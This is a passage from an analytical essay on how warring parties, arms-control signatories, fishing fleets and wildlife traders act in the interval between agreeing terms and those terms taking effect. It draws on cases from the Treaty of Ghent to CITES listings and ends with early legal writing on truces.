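British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814 to end the War of 1812. Under Article 1, hostilities would cease when both governments had ratified the treaty, and the two sides were to exchange ratifications in Washington. Britain ratified within days, but the document had to cross the Atlantic in winter and did not reach New York until 11 February 1815. It reached Washington on 14 February, the Senate approved it on 16 February, and the two sides exchanged ratifications the next day.

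The Battle of New Orleans fell inside this interval. On 8 January, fifteen days after the signing and forty days before the exchange, a British army under Sir Edward Pakenham attacked Andrew Jackson's defences outside the city. The attack failed, with about two thousand British casualties. The two countries were still at war under the terms they had agreed, and neither general had broken those terms, though people often describe the battle as fought after the war had ended.

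Neither general knew of the signing, but their ignorance only partly explains the battle. In October 1814, Lord Bathurst, the British secretary for war, had warned Pakenham that he might hear of a signed treaty during the campaign and told him to keep fighting until he had official word that the president had ratified it. A faster ship from Ghent would therefore not have stopped the attack. Only faster ratification could have, and that required the text to cross the ocean to Washington and news of ratification to travel on to Louisiana.

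Bathurst's order shows that the British government was willing to keep fighting between signing and ratification, but not that it hoped to keep what it captured. His stated concern was that the Americans might refuse to ratify. The British campaign also began before the signing, and troops were ashore near New Orleans by 23 December. Most importantly, Article 1 required both sides to return territory taken during the war or after the signing, apart from some disputed islands, so Britain would have been obliged to return New Orleans if it had captured the city. Some writers have suspected that Britain would have found a reason to keep it. The closest comparison is Fort Bowyer, near Mobile, which the British captured a few days before the exchange of ratifications and then returned.

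The negotiators used a different rule for ships. Crews could sell or burn a captured ship long before news of peace arrived, and a captain in the Indian Ocean would hear of it months after one off Virginia. Article 2 therefore divided the world into zones, each with a period that ran from ratification. Each side had to return any vessel it captured in a zone after that zone's period expired. The dates below count from 17 February 1815.

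| Where the capture took place | Period | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| North American coast between 23° and 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 days | 1 March |
| The rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, the British and Irish channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 days | 19 March |
| The North Sea, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 days | 29 March |
| The Atlantic from the equator to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 days | 18 April |
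| All other places south of the equator | 90 days | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 days | 17 June |

Immediately after ratification, both governments had to send orders to stop fighting, so these periods did not permit anyone to continue. They settled who kept a captured ship if the orders came too late, without any inquiry into what the captain had known. Unlike the negotiators of 1609, those at Ghent included nothing in this article to bring the date forward if news arrived early.

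Charles Stewart, captain of the American frigate *Constitution*, deliberately used this interval with partial knowledge. On 8 February, off the coast of Spain, he learned that negotiators had signed a treaty. He reasoned that the war would continue until ratification and carried on with his cruise. On 20 February, near Madeira, he captured two British warships, the *Cyane* and the *Levant*. The governments had exchanged ratifications three days earlier, which he could not have known, but the zone's thirty-day period had almost four weeks left. A British squadron retook the *Levant* on 11 March, also within the period, and the United States kept the *Cyane*.

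The last naval action of the war took place on 30 June 1815, in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. The American sloop *Peacock*, under Lewis Warrington, met the *Nautilus*, a smaller brig belonging to the English East India Company. The strait lies about six degrees south of the equator, so the 90-day period applied there, and it had expired 43 days earlier. Even the longest period, 120 days, had ended almost two weeks earlier.

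When the ships came within hailing distance, the commander of the *Nautilus*, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, asked whether Warrington knew of the peace. Warrington replied that he did not, and told Boyce that if there was peace, he should haul down his flag as a sign of it. Boyce refused. He surrendered after a short exchange of fire that killed at least six of the brig's Indian sailors. Warrington read the evidence of the peace the next day and released the ship.

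Each side suspected the other of pretending. Warrington reported that he had thought the talk of peace was a trick to let the brig reach the protection of a nearby fort. He had some grounds for this, since a weaker ship could benefit from inventing a peace and he had left New York in January, before the treaty arrived. But British officials from the shore had come aboard the *Peacock* shortly before the firing began. Warrington wrote that his crew had sent them below without questioning them, and that they did not mention the peace. The harbour official among them later claimed that he had told one of Warrington's officers about it.

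If the official was right, at least one officer on the *Peacock* knew of the claim before the first shot, and Warrington's ignorance was partly a choice. But both accounts come from men with an obvious interest in the answer, and neither proves what Warrington believed. He could also have waited. The *Peacock* was much the stronger ship, and by taking an hour to examine the officials' news he would have risked little except that the brig might reach the fort. Article 2 required him to give up the *Nautilus* whatever he had believed, but it did not compensate the families of the dead.

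## Ceasefires with an hour announced in advance

By 1918 a commander in chief could announce a ceasefire to a whole front by telegraph, but negotiators still left an interval of hours or days, partly so that orders could reach front-line troops and partly because some parties wanted the time. Either side can use the interval to plan a last attack, but armies also keep attacking because nobody has told them to stop. An attack is more likely to have been planned to exploit the interval if the terms let the attacker keep what it was fighting for and if it fought harder once it knew the end was near.

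### The armistice of 11 November 1918

Germany and the Allies signed the armistice at 5:10 a.m., and it took effect at 11 a.m. A radio broadcast from the Eiffel Tower announced it at 5:40, and London had the news before 6:00, according to the blog Behind Their Lines (2017). *This Day In History* recounts that Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander in chief, telegraphed the hour to all his commanders, but they ordered the fighting to continue through the morning.

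Nearly 11,000 men, more than 3,500 of them American, were killed, wounded or missing on 11 November 1918, according to *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), a post on a British government history blog. That total includes men hit before the signing, so it overstates the casualties between the signing and the ceasefire.

General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces, disapproved of the armistice and did not tell his commanders to suspend new attacks. Each of them decided for himself, and in some places the fighting was fierce until 11 a.m. History Learning's *November 11th 1918* reports that the American 89th Division suffered about 300 casualties attacking the town of Stenay. That account is not very reliable, since it also misreports the day's 11,000 casualties as deaths.

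The ground was worth very little because the armistice required Germany to leave all occupied territory within 14 days. The Americans would have had Stenay by 25 November without attacking it. In terms of the inequality for Arden's convoys, r was close to 1. Existing orders and Pershing's silence therefore explain the last attacks better than a plan to improve the final line. A commander who expected the armistice to fail could still have wanted a better position for the next battle. Pershing also thought the Allies should defeat Germany more thoroughly before they stopped, but six hours of local attacks could hardly have achieved that.

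A year later, Pershing had to answer questions about the conduct of the war before a US House committee. The hearing was friendly, according to RealClearHistory's *Wasted American Lives on Armistice Day* (2016).

### Lebanon, August 2006

On 11 August 2006, a month into the war between Israel and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1701, which called for a ceasefire. The Israeli and Lebanese cabinets then met separately to set the hour, and the ceasefire began at 8 a.m. on 14 August. For part of the time in between, both sides could see that the war was about to end but did not know exactly when.

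Both sides fired more in those days. Hezbollah launched 252 rockets on the last day, its highest daily total of the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel’s Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*. Israel intensified its bombardment, particularly with cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. UN officials estimated that the last 72 hours accounted for 90 per cent of Israel's cluster munition use in the war.

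The 90 per cent figure is imprecise. Jan Egeland, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, gave it when assessors knew of 359 strike locations, according to Democracy Now!'s *UN*. By January 2008 the list had grown to 962, and Human Rights Watch put the number hit in the last 72 hours at more than 850. That is also close to 90 per cent, so Human Rights Watch's number may be the earlier percentage applied to the longer list rather than a separate count. The 72 hours began at 8 a.m. on 11 August in Lebanon (1 a.m. in New York), before the Security Council had voted.

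Other evidence does support a large increase. Officials in several villages described one, and UN peacekeepers' records of the firing show one. An Israeli soldier recalled that in the last 72 hours "we fired all the munitions we had", without even changing the direction of the gun. But a launcher commander in a reserve rocket unit told Human Rights Watch that his unit fired most heavily around the beginning of August, and less after that because it ran short of ammunition.

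Lawyers for the Israeli army told Human Rights Watch that the ceasefire talks had not changed the army's operational decisions, because it considered itself still in combat. The army also said that when it fired cluster munitions at built-up areas, it was responding to rockets launched from those areas. Hezbollah had also increased its rocket fire, which gives this claim some support. But Human Rights Watch found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one of the more than 40 towns and villages it visited, and doubted that specific targets could explain such a large barrage. Its researchers acknowledged that most potential witnesses had fled or were hiding indoors, which made it hard to prove that no fighters had been there.

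The barrage took no ground, but submunitions that failed to explode turned fields and gardens into something like minefields, which could have hindered Hezbollah's return to its launching sites. Deminers estimated that about a quarter failed to explode, while Israel put the figure below a tenth. One soldier said his commander told the unit to wait until Hezbollah found the "little presents" they had left. The remark shows that the commander knew about the unexploded submunitions, but not that the army fired in order to leave them there. A gun crew that fires everything at one spot may just be using up its ammunition before the war ends. In that case, the approaching ceasefire caused firing that brought no military advantage.

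The ceasefire largely held in the weeks that followed, but the submunitions killed or injured at least 192 civilians and 29 deminers between the end of the fighting and mid-January 2008.

### Debaltseve, February 2015

In eastern Ukraine, government troops held Debaltseve, a railway junction that Russian-backed separatists wanted. On 12 February 2015, negotiators in Minsk reached the Minsk II agreement, which set a ceasefire for midnight at the start of 15 February. Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, had wanted it to begin immediately, according to Meduza's *They were shooting before, they're still shooting now* (2015). The agreement left open who would hold Debaltseve (RANE, *A Cease-Fire Takes Effect in Ukraine*, 2015).

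The separatists and Russian military units spent the interval trying to isolate the Ukrainian positions there and force a withdrawal. The Moscow Times' *Fighting Intensifies in Ukraine Ahead of Midnight Cease-Fire* (2015) reported that, on the last day, the Ukrainian military said the rebels were trying to enlarge their territory before midnight. Ukraine had an interest in saying so, but Meduza and RANE describe the same aim. Nobody had promised to hand the town over, as the Germans had at Stenay, so whoever held it when the firing stopped could expect to keep it. Of the attacks described here, this is the clearest attempt to improve a final position. But it wasn't purely a response to the deadline, because the two sides had been fighting heavily around the town for weeks.

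Most of the front went quiet at midnight. On 15 February, monitors from the OSCE (2015), a European security organisation, reported that the two sides were observing the ceasefire apart from some incidents, including at Debaltseve. Two days later, they reported heavy fighting in and around the town, while many other places remained calm. According to a US State Department statement in the International Business Times, the separatists had publicly refused to observe the ceasefire at Debaltseve and had not guaranteed the monitors safe access. The statement also gave an early count of five deaths and 25 injuries from ceasefire violations.

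Ukrainian forces retreated from Debaltseve on 18 February with heavy losses. The separatists captured the town in breach of the ceasefire, which had begun more than three days earlier. Their attacks between 12 and 14 February came before the ceasefire and so did not breach it, but they probably made the capture easier by weakening the defenders and cutting them off.

An immediate ceasefire might not have saved the town, since fighters who ignored the deadline on 15 February could have ignored one on 12 February too. But it would have turned three days of permitted attacks into violations and given the mediators grounds to object while Ukraine still held its positions.

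The separatists gained from the breach. They still held Debaltseve when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and neither side had formally abandoned Minsk II over the town's capture. OSW's *‘Hybrid’ truce in the Donbas* (2015), written in the week of the retreat, predicted that the defeat would also weaken Kyiv in later negotiations with Russia. Putting the agreement at risk did the separatists little harm, because Ukraine and its partners still wanted a ceasefire on the rest of the front.

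### Israel and Iran, June 2025

US President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran on the evening of 23 June 2025, after almost two weeks of war. Full Fact's *What do we know about the Israel-Iran ceasefire timeline* (2025) reports that he wrote it would start in about six hours, when both sides had completed their "in progress, final missions". According to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, Iran was to stop within six hours and Israel within twelve, and the war would officially end after twenty-four.

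Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied that there was any agreement. But he said Iran had no intention of continuing if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time, according to the Manila Bulletin's *A whirlwind 48 hours* (2025). His deadline was three and a half hours earlier than Trump's. The table shows these deadlines in US Eastern Time, alongside the attacks listed in *Iran Update Special Report, June 24, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW).

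| US Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June, shortly after 6 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire |
| 8:30 p.m. | Araghchi's deadline for Israel |
| Between 5 p.m. and midnight | Iran launches five missile attacks |
| 24 June, midnight | Announced start of the ceasefire |
| 12:06 a.m. | Iran attacks again |
| About 3:25 a.m. | Iran's last attack |
| About 6 a.m. | Israel's deadline under the phased timetable |
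| About 7:35 a.m. | Israel's last attack |

The phased timetable had the same weakness as a truce that binds each army only when it receives notice, because Iran was to stop six hours before Israel. The reference to final missions also allowed both sides to finish attacks already under way, and may have encouraged new ones.

Before midnight, Israel struck military infrastructure and a prominent nuclear scientist, according to Long War Journal's *Israel and Iran trade strikes, ceasefire goes into effect (June 24 updates)* (2025). An Iranian missile killed four people in a residential building in Beersheba, in southern Israel. Good Morning America wrote that Iran reported at least 15 deaths from strikes around the country in the final hours. Trump later complained that Israel dropped its biggest load of bombs as soon as the deal was made, and said it should not have used everything in the first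 hour when it had been told it had twelve.

Israel's strikes could bring an advantage that lasted beyond the deadline, because killing a scientist is irreversible and destroyed military equipment takes time to replace. But Israel had been attacking such targets since the war began and might have struck these ones anyway. Trump's complaint is the best evidence that Israel sped up its attacks after the announcement, although he was angry with Israel when he made it. Iran gained no comparable military advantage from hitting a residential building, but it may have wanted to show that it could still retaliate.

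The attack at 12:06 a.m. could have come from a crew that received its order late or was slow to carry it out. That explanation is much less convincing for the attack at 3:25 a.m. Israel's last attack came more than seven hours after the announced start, but only about an hour and a half after Israel's own deadline in the phased timetable. Because the hour was unclear, each government could accuse the other of cheating. The ceasefire nevertheless lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

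A ten-day truce between Israel and Lebanon began at midnight between 16 and 17 April 2026, local time. Israel's military said it had struck more than 380 Hezbollah targets over the previous day, and Hezbollah rockets injured three people in Israel in the final hours, according to Xinhua's *10-day ceasefire between Israel, Lebanon goes into effect* (2026). Africanews' *Lebanon truce takes effect as damaged Qasmiyeh bridge reopens* (2026) reported that Israeli strikes hit the Qasmiyeh Bridge, an important crossing over the Litani River, hours before the deadline. Wrecking a bridge can hamper an enemy's movements well into a truce, but residents were crossing this one again at first light. Israel's total covers a whole day, so it doesn't show whether the pace of strikes rose after Trump announced the truce.

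### How often fighting increases before a ceasefire

These cases cannot show how often parties exploit the interval, because they are well known partly for their violent last hours. Ceasefires that both sides entered quietly attract much less attention, and a sample would have to include them to measure the frequency.

*Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence. It studies civil wars using weekly battle deaths in 170 countries from 1989 to 2018. The study takes its ceasefires from a data set that lists at least 2,202 between 1989 and 2020, leaving out local truces, renewals and agreements meant to end a conflict permanently. Its model assumes that in any week a country is in one of three states: no violence, stable violence or intensified violence. The model infers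 the state from the death counts and estimates the chance of moving between states from one week to the next.

Violence was more likely to intensify, and less likely to end, in the two weeks before the week a ceasefire began. For a country with average characteristics, the estimates imply that in those weeks the weekly chance of moving from stable to intensified violence rises from about 0.25 to 1.4 per cent, and the chance of moving from intensified violence to none falls from about 9 to 2.6 per cent. Once a ceasefire is in effect, the chance of moving from stable violence to none is about three and a half times its usual level.

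Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest available estimates of battle deaths. Both versions showed these changes before a ceasefire. However, deaths within a period of intensified violence rose before a ceasefire with the low estimates and fell with the high ones.

They suggest that parties fight harder before a ceasefire to gain the strongest position they can. But they also point out that heavier fighting gives the parties more reason to seek a ceasefire. This could produce the same increase in the data even if nobody was trying to exploit the delay.

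The two-week window makes the result harder to apply to the interval between agreement and ceasefire. Williams and colleagues chose two weeks because negotiators usually reach ceasefires quickly and take a few days to put them into effect, so the window includes bargaining before any terms are agreed. It can also miss the interval entirely, because the model counts the whole week in which a ceasefire starts as part of the ceasefire. Minsk II was agreed on a Thursday and took effect that Sunday. If weeks run from Monday to Sunday, the attacks on Debaltseve during the interval would count as violence during the ceasefire.

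The study is therefore good evidence that civil wars often become more violent in the weeks before a ceasefire, but weak evidence about what happens between the agreement and the start of the ceasefire. It also excludes wars between states, such as those of 1918 and 2025. A direct test would need the date the parties agreed to each ceasefire and reliable daily death counts. Many of the daily records are too imprecise, so Williams and colleagues used weekly totals.

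## Rushes before arms limits and conservation bans

A ceasefire requires armies to stop entirely, and the last hours of firing often gain them nothing they can keep. Limits on weapons or fishing usually restrict something that took years to build up, and a party that tests a warhead or lands a catch before the deadline keeps the benefit. A cap on training compute would be more like these limits than like a ceasefire. Governments and researchers also keep records of tests, ships and catches, so we can compare the period between an agreement and its deadline with ordinary years.

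### Large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It banned nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a US government fact sheet. The limit applied only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing.

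The two governments did not need all that time to prepare to monitor each other. According to the fact sheet, each could already distinguish an underground explosion of that size from an earthquake without the other's help. But they had left nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, to a separate agreement, which they negotiated during the interval. Without it, either side could have called a large weapon test a civil engineering project. This was a legitimate reason for some delay, although they could have capped declared weapon tests at once.

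The United States conducted about a dozen tests above the limit during the interval, or about seven a year, according to yield ranges that the US government later published. It had conducted only a couple in the three and a half years before the signing. The contrast with the late 1960s is smaller, since it averaged two or three such tests a year then.

The tests also clustered near the deadline. The first came in May 1975, ten months after the signing, and more than half took place in the first three months of 1976, including two on 17 March. This may be because large tests need deep shafts, which, like Arden's 90-day bridge, take months to prepare.

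The United States stood to gain from these tests because it was developing the W78, a warhead of about 335 kilotons for its Minuteman missiles, and could not test a weapon of that size at full yield after March 1976. It could keep what it learned from earlier tests, so r was close to zero. The timing strongly suggests that the deadline caused tests to be held earlier. It doesn't show how many tests the deadline added, because the weapons laboratories would have wanted to test new warheads even without a treaty.

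The Soviet record shows no similar rush. The Soviet Union conducted roughly five tests above the limit during the interval, the last in October 1975. It had conducted at least as many in 1972 and 1973, including its largest underground explosions. These counts are less certain than the American ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper critical of the agreement, put the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet yields at a factor of two, so that a 150-kiloton test could occasionally look like one of 300 kilotons. This uncertainty could change the count of tests near the limit, but the Soviet Union still conducted no large tests in the last five months of the interval.

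One possible reason for the difference is that the Soviet Union had less left to test. The Heritage Foundation paper reports sceptics' fear that the treaty would freeze a large Soviet advantage in high-yield warheads. If they were right, the United States had more reason to use the interval. But Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, explains that missiles could by then carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, which greatly reduced both sides' need for tests of extremely high yield. This made the limit easier to accept and reduced the value of a last series of tests.

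Neither government ratified the treaty for many years. In 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit pending ratification, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two sides agreed on stronger verification. The verification gap for tests slightly above 150 kilotons therefore lasted more than fourteen years.

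### The battleship *Mutsu*

The nuclear limit was the same for both sides, whatever they had tested before. When an agreement instead lets each side keep what it already has, the parties must also decide what counts as already existing. Negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference faced this problem with one Japanese ship.

The Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the other delegations with a list of ships to scrap and a proposal to stop building battleships for ten years. He wanted the American, British and Japanese battle fleets to keep a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. He proposed keeping many finished ships but scrapping those still under construction, and he counted Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished.

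Japan replied that *Mutsu* was complete. Its navy had commissioned her on 24 October, nineteen days before Hughes spoke. The Americans and British argued that she was unfinished. Scrapping her would have been unpopular because Japanese schoolchildren had given money towards her construction. She was also one of the most powerful ships in the world, and only her sister ship *Nagato* and the American *Maryland* shared her 16-inch guns.

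Japan kept *Mutsu*, but the United States and Britain received allowances to preserve the balance.

| Country | New ships it could keep or build | Older ships it agreed to scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, which Hughes had offered to scrap | *Delaware* and *North Dakota* |
| Britain | Two new battleships, later named *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Four older battleships |

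The exception for *Mutsu* let the other two powers complete four more battleships with 16-inch guns. Total tonnage changed little because the powers gave up older ships in exchange, but the newer ships were much more powerful. Japan gained less from *Mutsu* than it would have if its rivals had accepted the ship without adding their own.

The dispute is weak evidence of a rush to exploit agreed terms. Japan had started building *Mutsu* in 1918, and nobody outside the American delegation knew Hughes's list until he read it out. Japan knew by the summer of 1921 that a conference was coming, and its navy may have hurried to finish the ship for that reason. But it could not have known that completion would decide which ships were kept.

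### How a future baseline date rewards a build-up

A government that knows how cuts will be measured can build up its arsenal first. Suppose that Arden and Brey each have 100 guns and agree to cut their artillery by a fifth, measured from whatever each has on day 30. If Arden brings in another 40 guns before then, it has 140 on the baseline date and can comply with the agreement while keeping 112, more than it had at the start. Brey, which brought in none, may keep 80.

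In the earlier inequality, r is only 0.2, because Arden gives up eight of its forty extra guns. A fixed ceiling of 80 guns each would have removed the reward, since Arden would have to send away every extra gun. The day 30 baseline also harms an agreement when both sides build up. If each reaches 140 guns, their ratio stays the same, but the cut leaves 224 guns in the valley instead of 160.

The reward for rushing can be larger before a limit on activity. Suppose a government will set each boat's annual fishing quota at its average catch over three years, the last of which has not yet begun. A boat that normally catches 100 tonnes a year catches 130 in the last year, which raises its quota from 100 tonnes to 110 for as long as the quota lasts. The owner might accept a loss on the extra 30 tonnes to secure the higher quota, so a baseline can encourage activity that would not otherwise have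 been worthwhile.

In September 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to limit developing countries' use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants and other chemicals. The limits would start in 2013 at each country's average use in 2009 and 2010, so a country that used more in those two years would get a larger allowance. Basing the limits on years before the agreement would have removed this incentive. But demand for air conditioning was already growing quickly, so an increase in 2009 and 2010 would not by itself show that a government had inflated its baseline.

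### The missile silo cut-off of 1972

The SALT I interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union also had a cut-off date that fell after the signing, but the delay seems to have caused no rush. The two sides signed on 26 May 1972 and promised not to start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. Either could finish a silo it had begun by then. The cut-off came 36 days after the signing and about three months before the agreement entered into force on 3 October.

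American officials counted 1,618 Soviet launchers built or under construction when the two sides signed, and they later treated that number as the Soviet ceiling. Starting many new silos just before signing would have raised the ceiling. The United States had 1,054 launchers and no plans to build more.

Several things made a rush unattractive. Five weeks was little time to choose and prepare unplanned sites. Satellites could detect the digging, and the US Congress still had to approve the agreement. The Soviet Union could also strengthen its force without building more silos, because it was about to put new missiles into existing ones, which the terms allowed within limits. The two delegations had also agreed that both sides would observe the terms from the day of signature. This promise did not clearly cover silos begun in June, because the terms permitted them until 1 July, but a sudden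 burst of construction would have made it look worthless.

In 1973 the United States observed new silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have breached the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side explained that they were protected launch-control posts. The United States accepted this after further discussion and more intelligence, but took several years to close the matter.

The submarine count was easier to inflate. Under the agreement, the number of Soviet missile submarines in service and under construction determined when the Soviet Union had to retire older launchers in exchange for new ones. Soviet negotiators claimed more submarines than US intelligence could count, and the two sides settled on a baseline of 740 missile launchers through negotiation. A party can therefore raise a baseline without building faster, by persuading the other side to count unfinished work.

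### Fishing before marine reserves closed

Arms limits offer few comparisons because only two or three countries are involved, each with its own plans. A fishing ban can provide a better test if similar waters nearby stay open. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to study the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California that belongs to Kiribati. Kiribati closed it to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015.

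They estimated daily fishing from satellite tracking of boats between 2012 and 2016. They then compared changes in fishing in the future reserve with changes around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Gilbert and Line Islands, where the waters stayed open, so that anything affecting both areas equally would cancel out. These waters are 500 to 1,000 kilometres from the reserve, under the same government, and boats there mostly fish for the same species of tuna.

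Until August 2013, fishing followed almost the same path in the future reserve and the comparison waters. McDermott and colleagues used Google searches to date the first public mention of a full closure to about 1 September 2013. After that, fishing rose in the future reserve but not in the comparison waters. When the ban began, fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero. They estimate that anticipation of the ban raised fishing by 130 per cent. The extra fishing equalled what the reserve prevented in its first year and a half.

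The result is somewhat surprising, because nobody owned the fish. On land, an owner who expects restrictions can sell or use up a resource that would otherwise have kept its value. Economic theory predicts that an open fishery will already have attracted so many boats that additional fishing brings no profit. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the fishery may not have reached that point, or that some fleets had something close to property rights through licences and local knowledge. They found that each fleet's increase was roughly proportional to its earlier share of fishing there, which supports the second explanation.

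International rules also capped the total number of days that one type of vessel, the purse seiner, could fish in the region, so some of these boats may have moved into the future reserve from other countries' waters rather than fished more overall. That would still leave the reserve with fewer fish at the start but would do less damage to tuna stocks as a whole.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the explanation altogether. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and say that fishing also rose in several other countries' waters and on the high seas. The objection is serious because El Niño moves tuna eastwards. The Gilbert Islands are west of the reserve and the Line Islands are east of it, so this movement could raise catches in the reserve without changing the average for the two chains. The comparison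 group would then not remove the effect of El Niño.

Two findings favour the original explanation. The estimate hardly changed when McDermott and colleagues accounted for sea surface temperature in each region. Fishing in the two areas also began to diverge in late 2013, whereas El Niño was strongest in 2015 and 2016, after the reserve had closed. But the Pacific was already warming in 2014, when much of the extra fishing took place, and surface temperature may not capture where the tuna went. In their reply, McDermott and colleagues agreed that the behaviour behind the surge needed more study. The fishing records show an increase before the closure, but how much of it the closure caused remains disputed.

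Good fishing can easily look like a rush, as a later closure in the Atlantic shows. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, studied a protected area off the north-eastern United States that President Barack Obama created on 15 September 2016. Most commercial fishing could continue there until 14 November, so crews had two months' notice.

Tuna boats fished in the area during those two months, although none had done so at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. This resembles the Pacific case, except that Lynham found fishing rose just as much in nearby waters that would stay open. He concluded that conditions were good that autumn both inside and outside the boundary. Squid and mackerel boats did not come, because the two months fell outside their main seasons there.

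The Atlantic area was also worth little to the boats. Even before the closure, the three fleets Lynham studied did more than 99 per cent of their fishing elsewhere. When President Donald Trump reopened the area in June 2020, they did not increase their fishing there relative to earlier trends. Boats have little reason to fish early in an area they barely use, so this closure is a weak test of what they would do before losing a valuable fishing ground.

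It does weaken the assumption that every closure would cause a surge. McDermott and colleagues calculate that the share of fisheries subject to overfishing would temporarily rise from 65 to 72 per cent if 30 per cent of the world's waters became reserves and boats everywhere responded as the team estimates they did in the Phoenix Islands. That calculation extends one disputed estimate to very different fisheries.

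### Wildlife trade before stricter listings

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade by listing species in appendices. *Towards informed and multi-faceted wildlife trade interventions* (Challender, Harrop and MacMillan, 2015) explains that Appendix II allows trade under permits, which exporting countries should grant only if the trade will not endanger the species in the wild. Appendix I prohibits nearly all commercial trade in wild specimens. Moving a species from Appendix II to Appendix I requires a two-thirds majority at a conference that meets every two or three years, so traders have plenty of warning.

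In 2007 the biologist Philippe Rivalan and his colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of trading before wildlife trade bans took effect. A ban generally took effect 240 to 420 days after a government proposed it, according to The Student Zone's *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007). At least 150 of those days came before the vote, when traders knew the proposed terms but not whether they would pass. The researchers found that legal imports could rise sharply in this period and suggested that traders were acquiring specimens or clearing stocks.

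Traders could also hope for higher prices later. ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, an Associated Press report, cites the researchers' example of rhino horn in South Korea, where the price rose by 400 per cent in the two years after a ban. At five times the original price, even a small stock bought in advance could cover the cost of storage and justify the risk of selling illegally. Buyers who stockpile AI chips before export controls have a similar reason to buy early.

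But the study had no comparison group like the open waters around Kiribati. It tracked trade in the species concerned over time, without a matched group of species that nobody had proposed to ban. People usually propose a ban because they are worried about trade in a species, so that trade might have risen that year anyway. A comparison with similar species under equal commercial pressure would help to separate the effect of the prospect of a ban from a rise that was already under way.

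The data also had problems. *Challenges of analyzing the global trade in CITES-listed wildlife* points out that the researchers used gross trade figures, which include re-exports. If one country exports 100 skins to a second, which re-exports them to a third, the total can show 200 skins. The researchers also did not report whether the specimens came from the wild or from captivity. A dealer who sells old stock before a ban increases trade without killing another animal. The researchers said further fieldwork was needed to establish how the increases affected wild populations.

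Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union offered elephants as a counterexample, telling the Associated Press that governments had made many listing proposals for them since 1989 without causing similar responses in illicit trade. Her example shows that a proposal does not always produce a rush, but it concerns illegal trade, which can change independently of the legal imports the study measured. Challender and colleagues note that CITES did not require governments to report illegal trade centrally, so a fall in recorded trade after a ban could mean that trade had stopped or that it had continued illegally.

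A more recent rush, to export West African rosewood, broke a rule that already applied. CITES officials had provisionally suspended the trade in March 2022 and announced a full suspension that June. EIA, an environmental campaign group, reports that China then imported more than 62,000 tonnes from Sierra Leone in July and August, and more than 15,000 from the Gambia. EIA interprets this as a rush in response to the second announcement. If so, exporters ignored the provisional suspension while nobody enforced it, then hurried when they expected enforcement. The figures record when the wood reached China, so some of it may have left port before the June notice.

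Governments still choose long delays for some species. CITES listings normally take effect 90 days after a conference, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) records an 18-month delay, until 5 June 2027, for several new Appendix II listings, including four kinds of water frog and a sea cucumber. Some tropical timber trees listed at the previous conference had a two-year delay. TRAFFIC's *CITES COP19 Decisions and listings come into force* warned of the risk that loggers would use the time to over-harvest and stockpile the wood. Because listings from the same conference now start at different times, researchers could compare trade in species with long and short delays, though they would have to account for why governments gave some species more time.

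## What the law requires before the terms bind

A government that acts before a deadline can usually argue that nothing yet forbids what it is doing. Lawyers have disagreed about the limits of that argument for four centuries. The older rules concern soldiers and captains who had not heard of a truce, while the modern rules mostly concern governments that have signed a treaty but are not yet parties to it.

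### Truces that subjects had not heard of

Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625. In the chapter *On Faith During the Continuance of War*, he explains that a truce binds the rulers who make it as soon as they conclude it. It binds their subjects only after public notice has given it the force of law, and notice in one town does not count as notice everywhere. Subjects who keep fighting before the truce binds them escape punishment, but the rulers must repair the damage.

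The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel made the same distinction in *The Law of Nations* (1758), reasoning that an unknown law cannot oblige anyone. If a captain who has not heard of a truce captures an enemy ship, he must return it, and his sovereign must see that he does. If he sinks the ship, Vattel treats the loss as an accident for which nobody owes anything, whereas under Grotius's rule the sovereign would have to pay for it.

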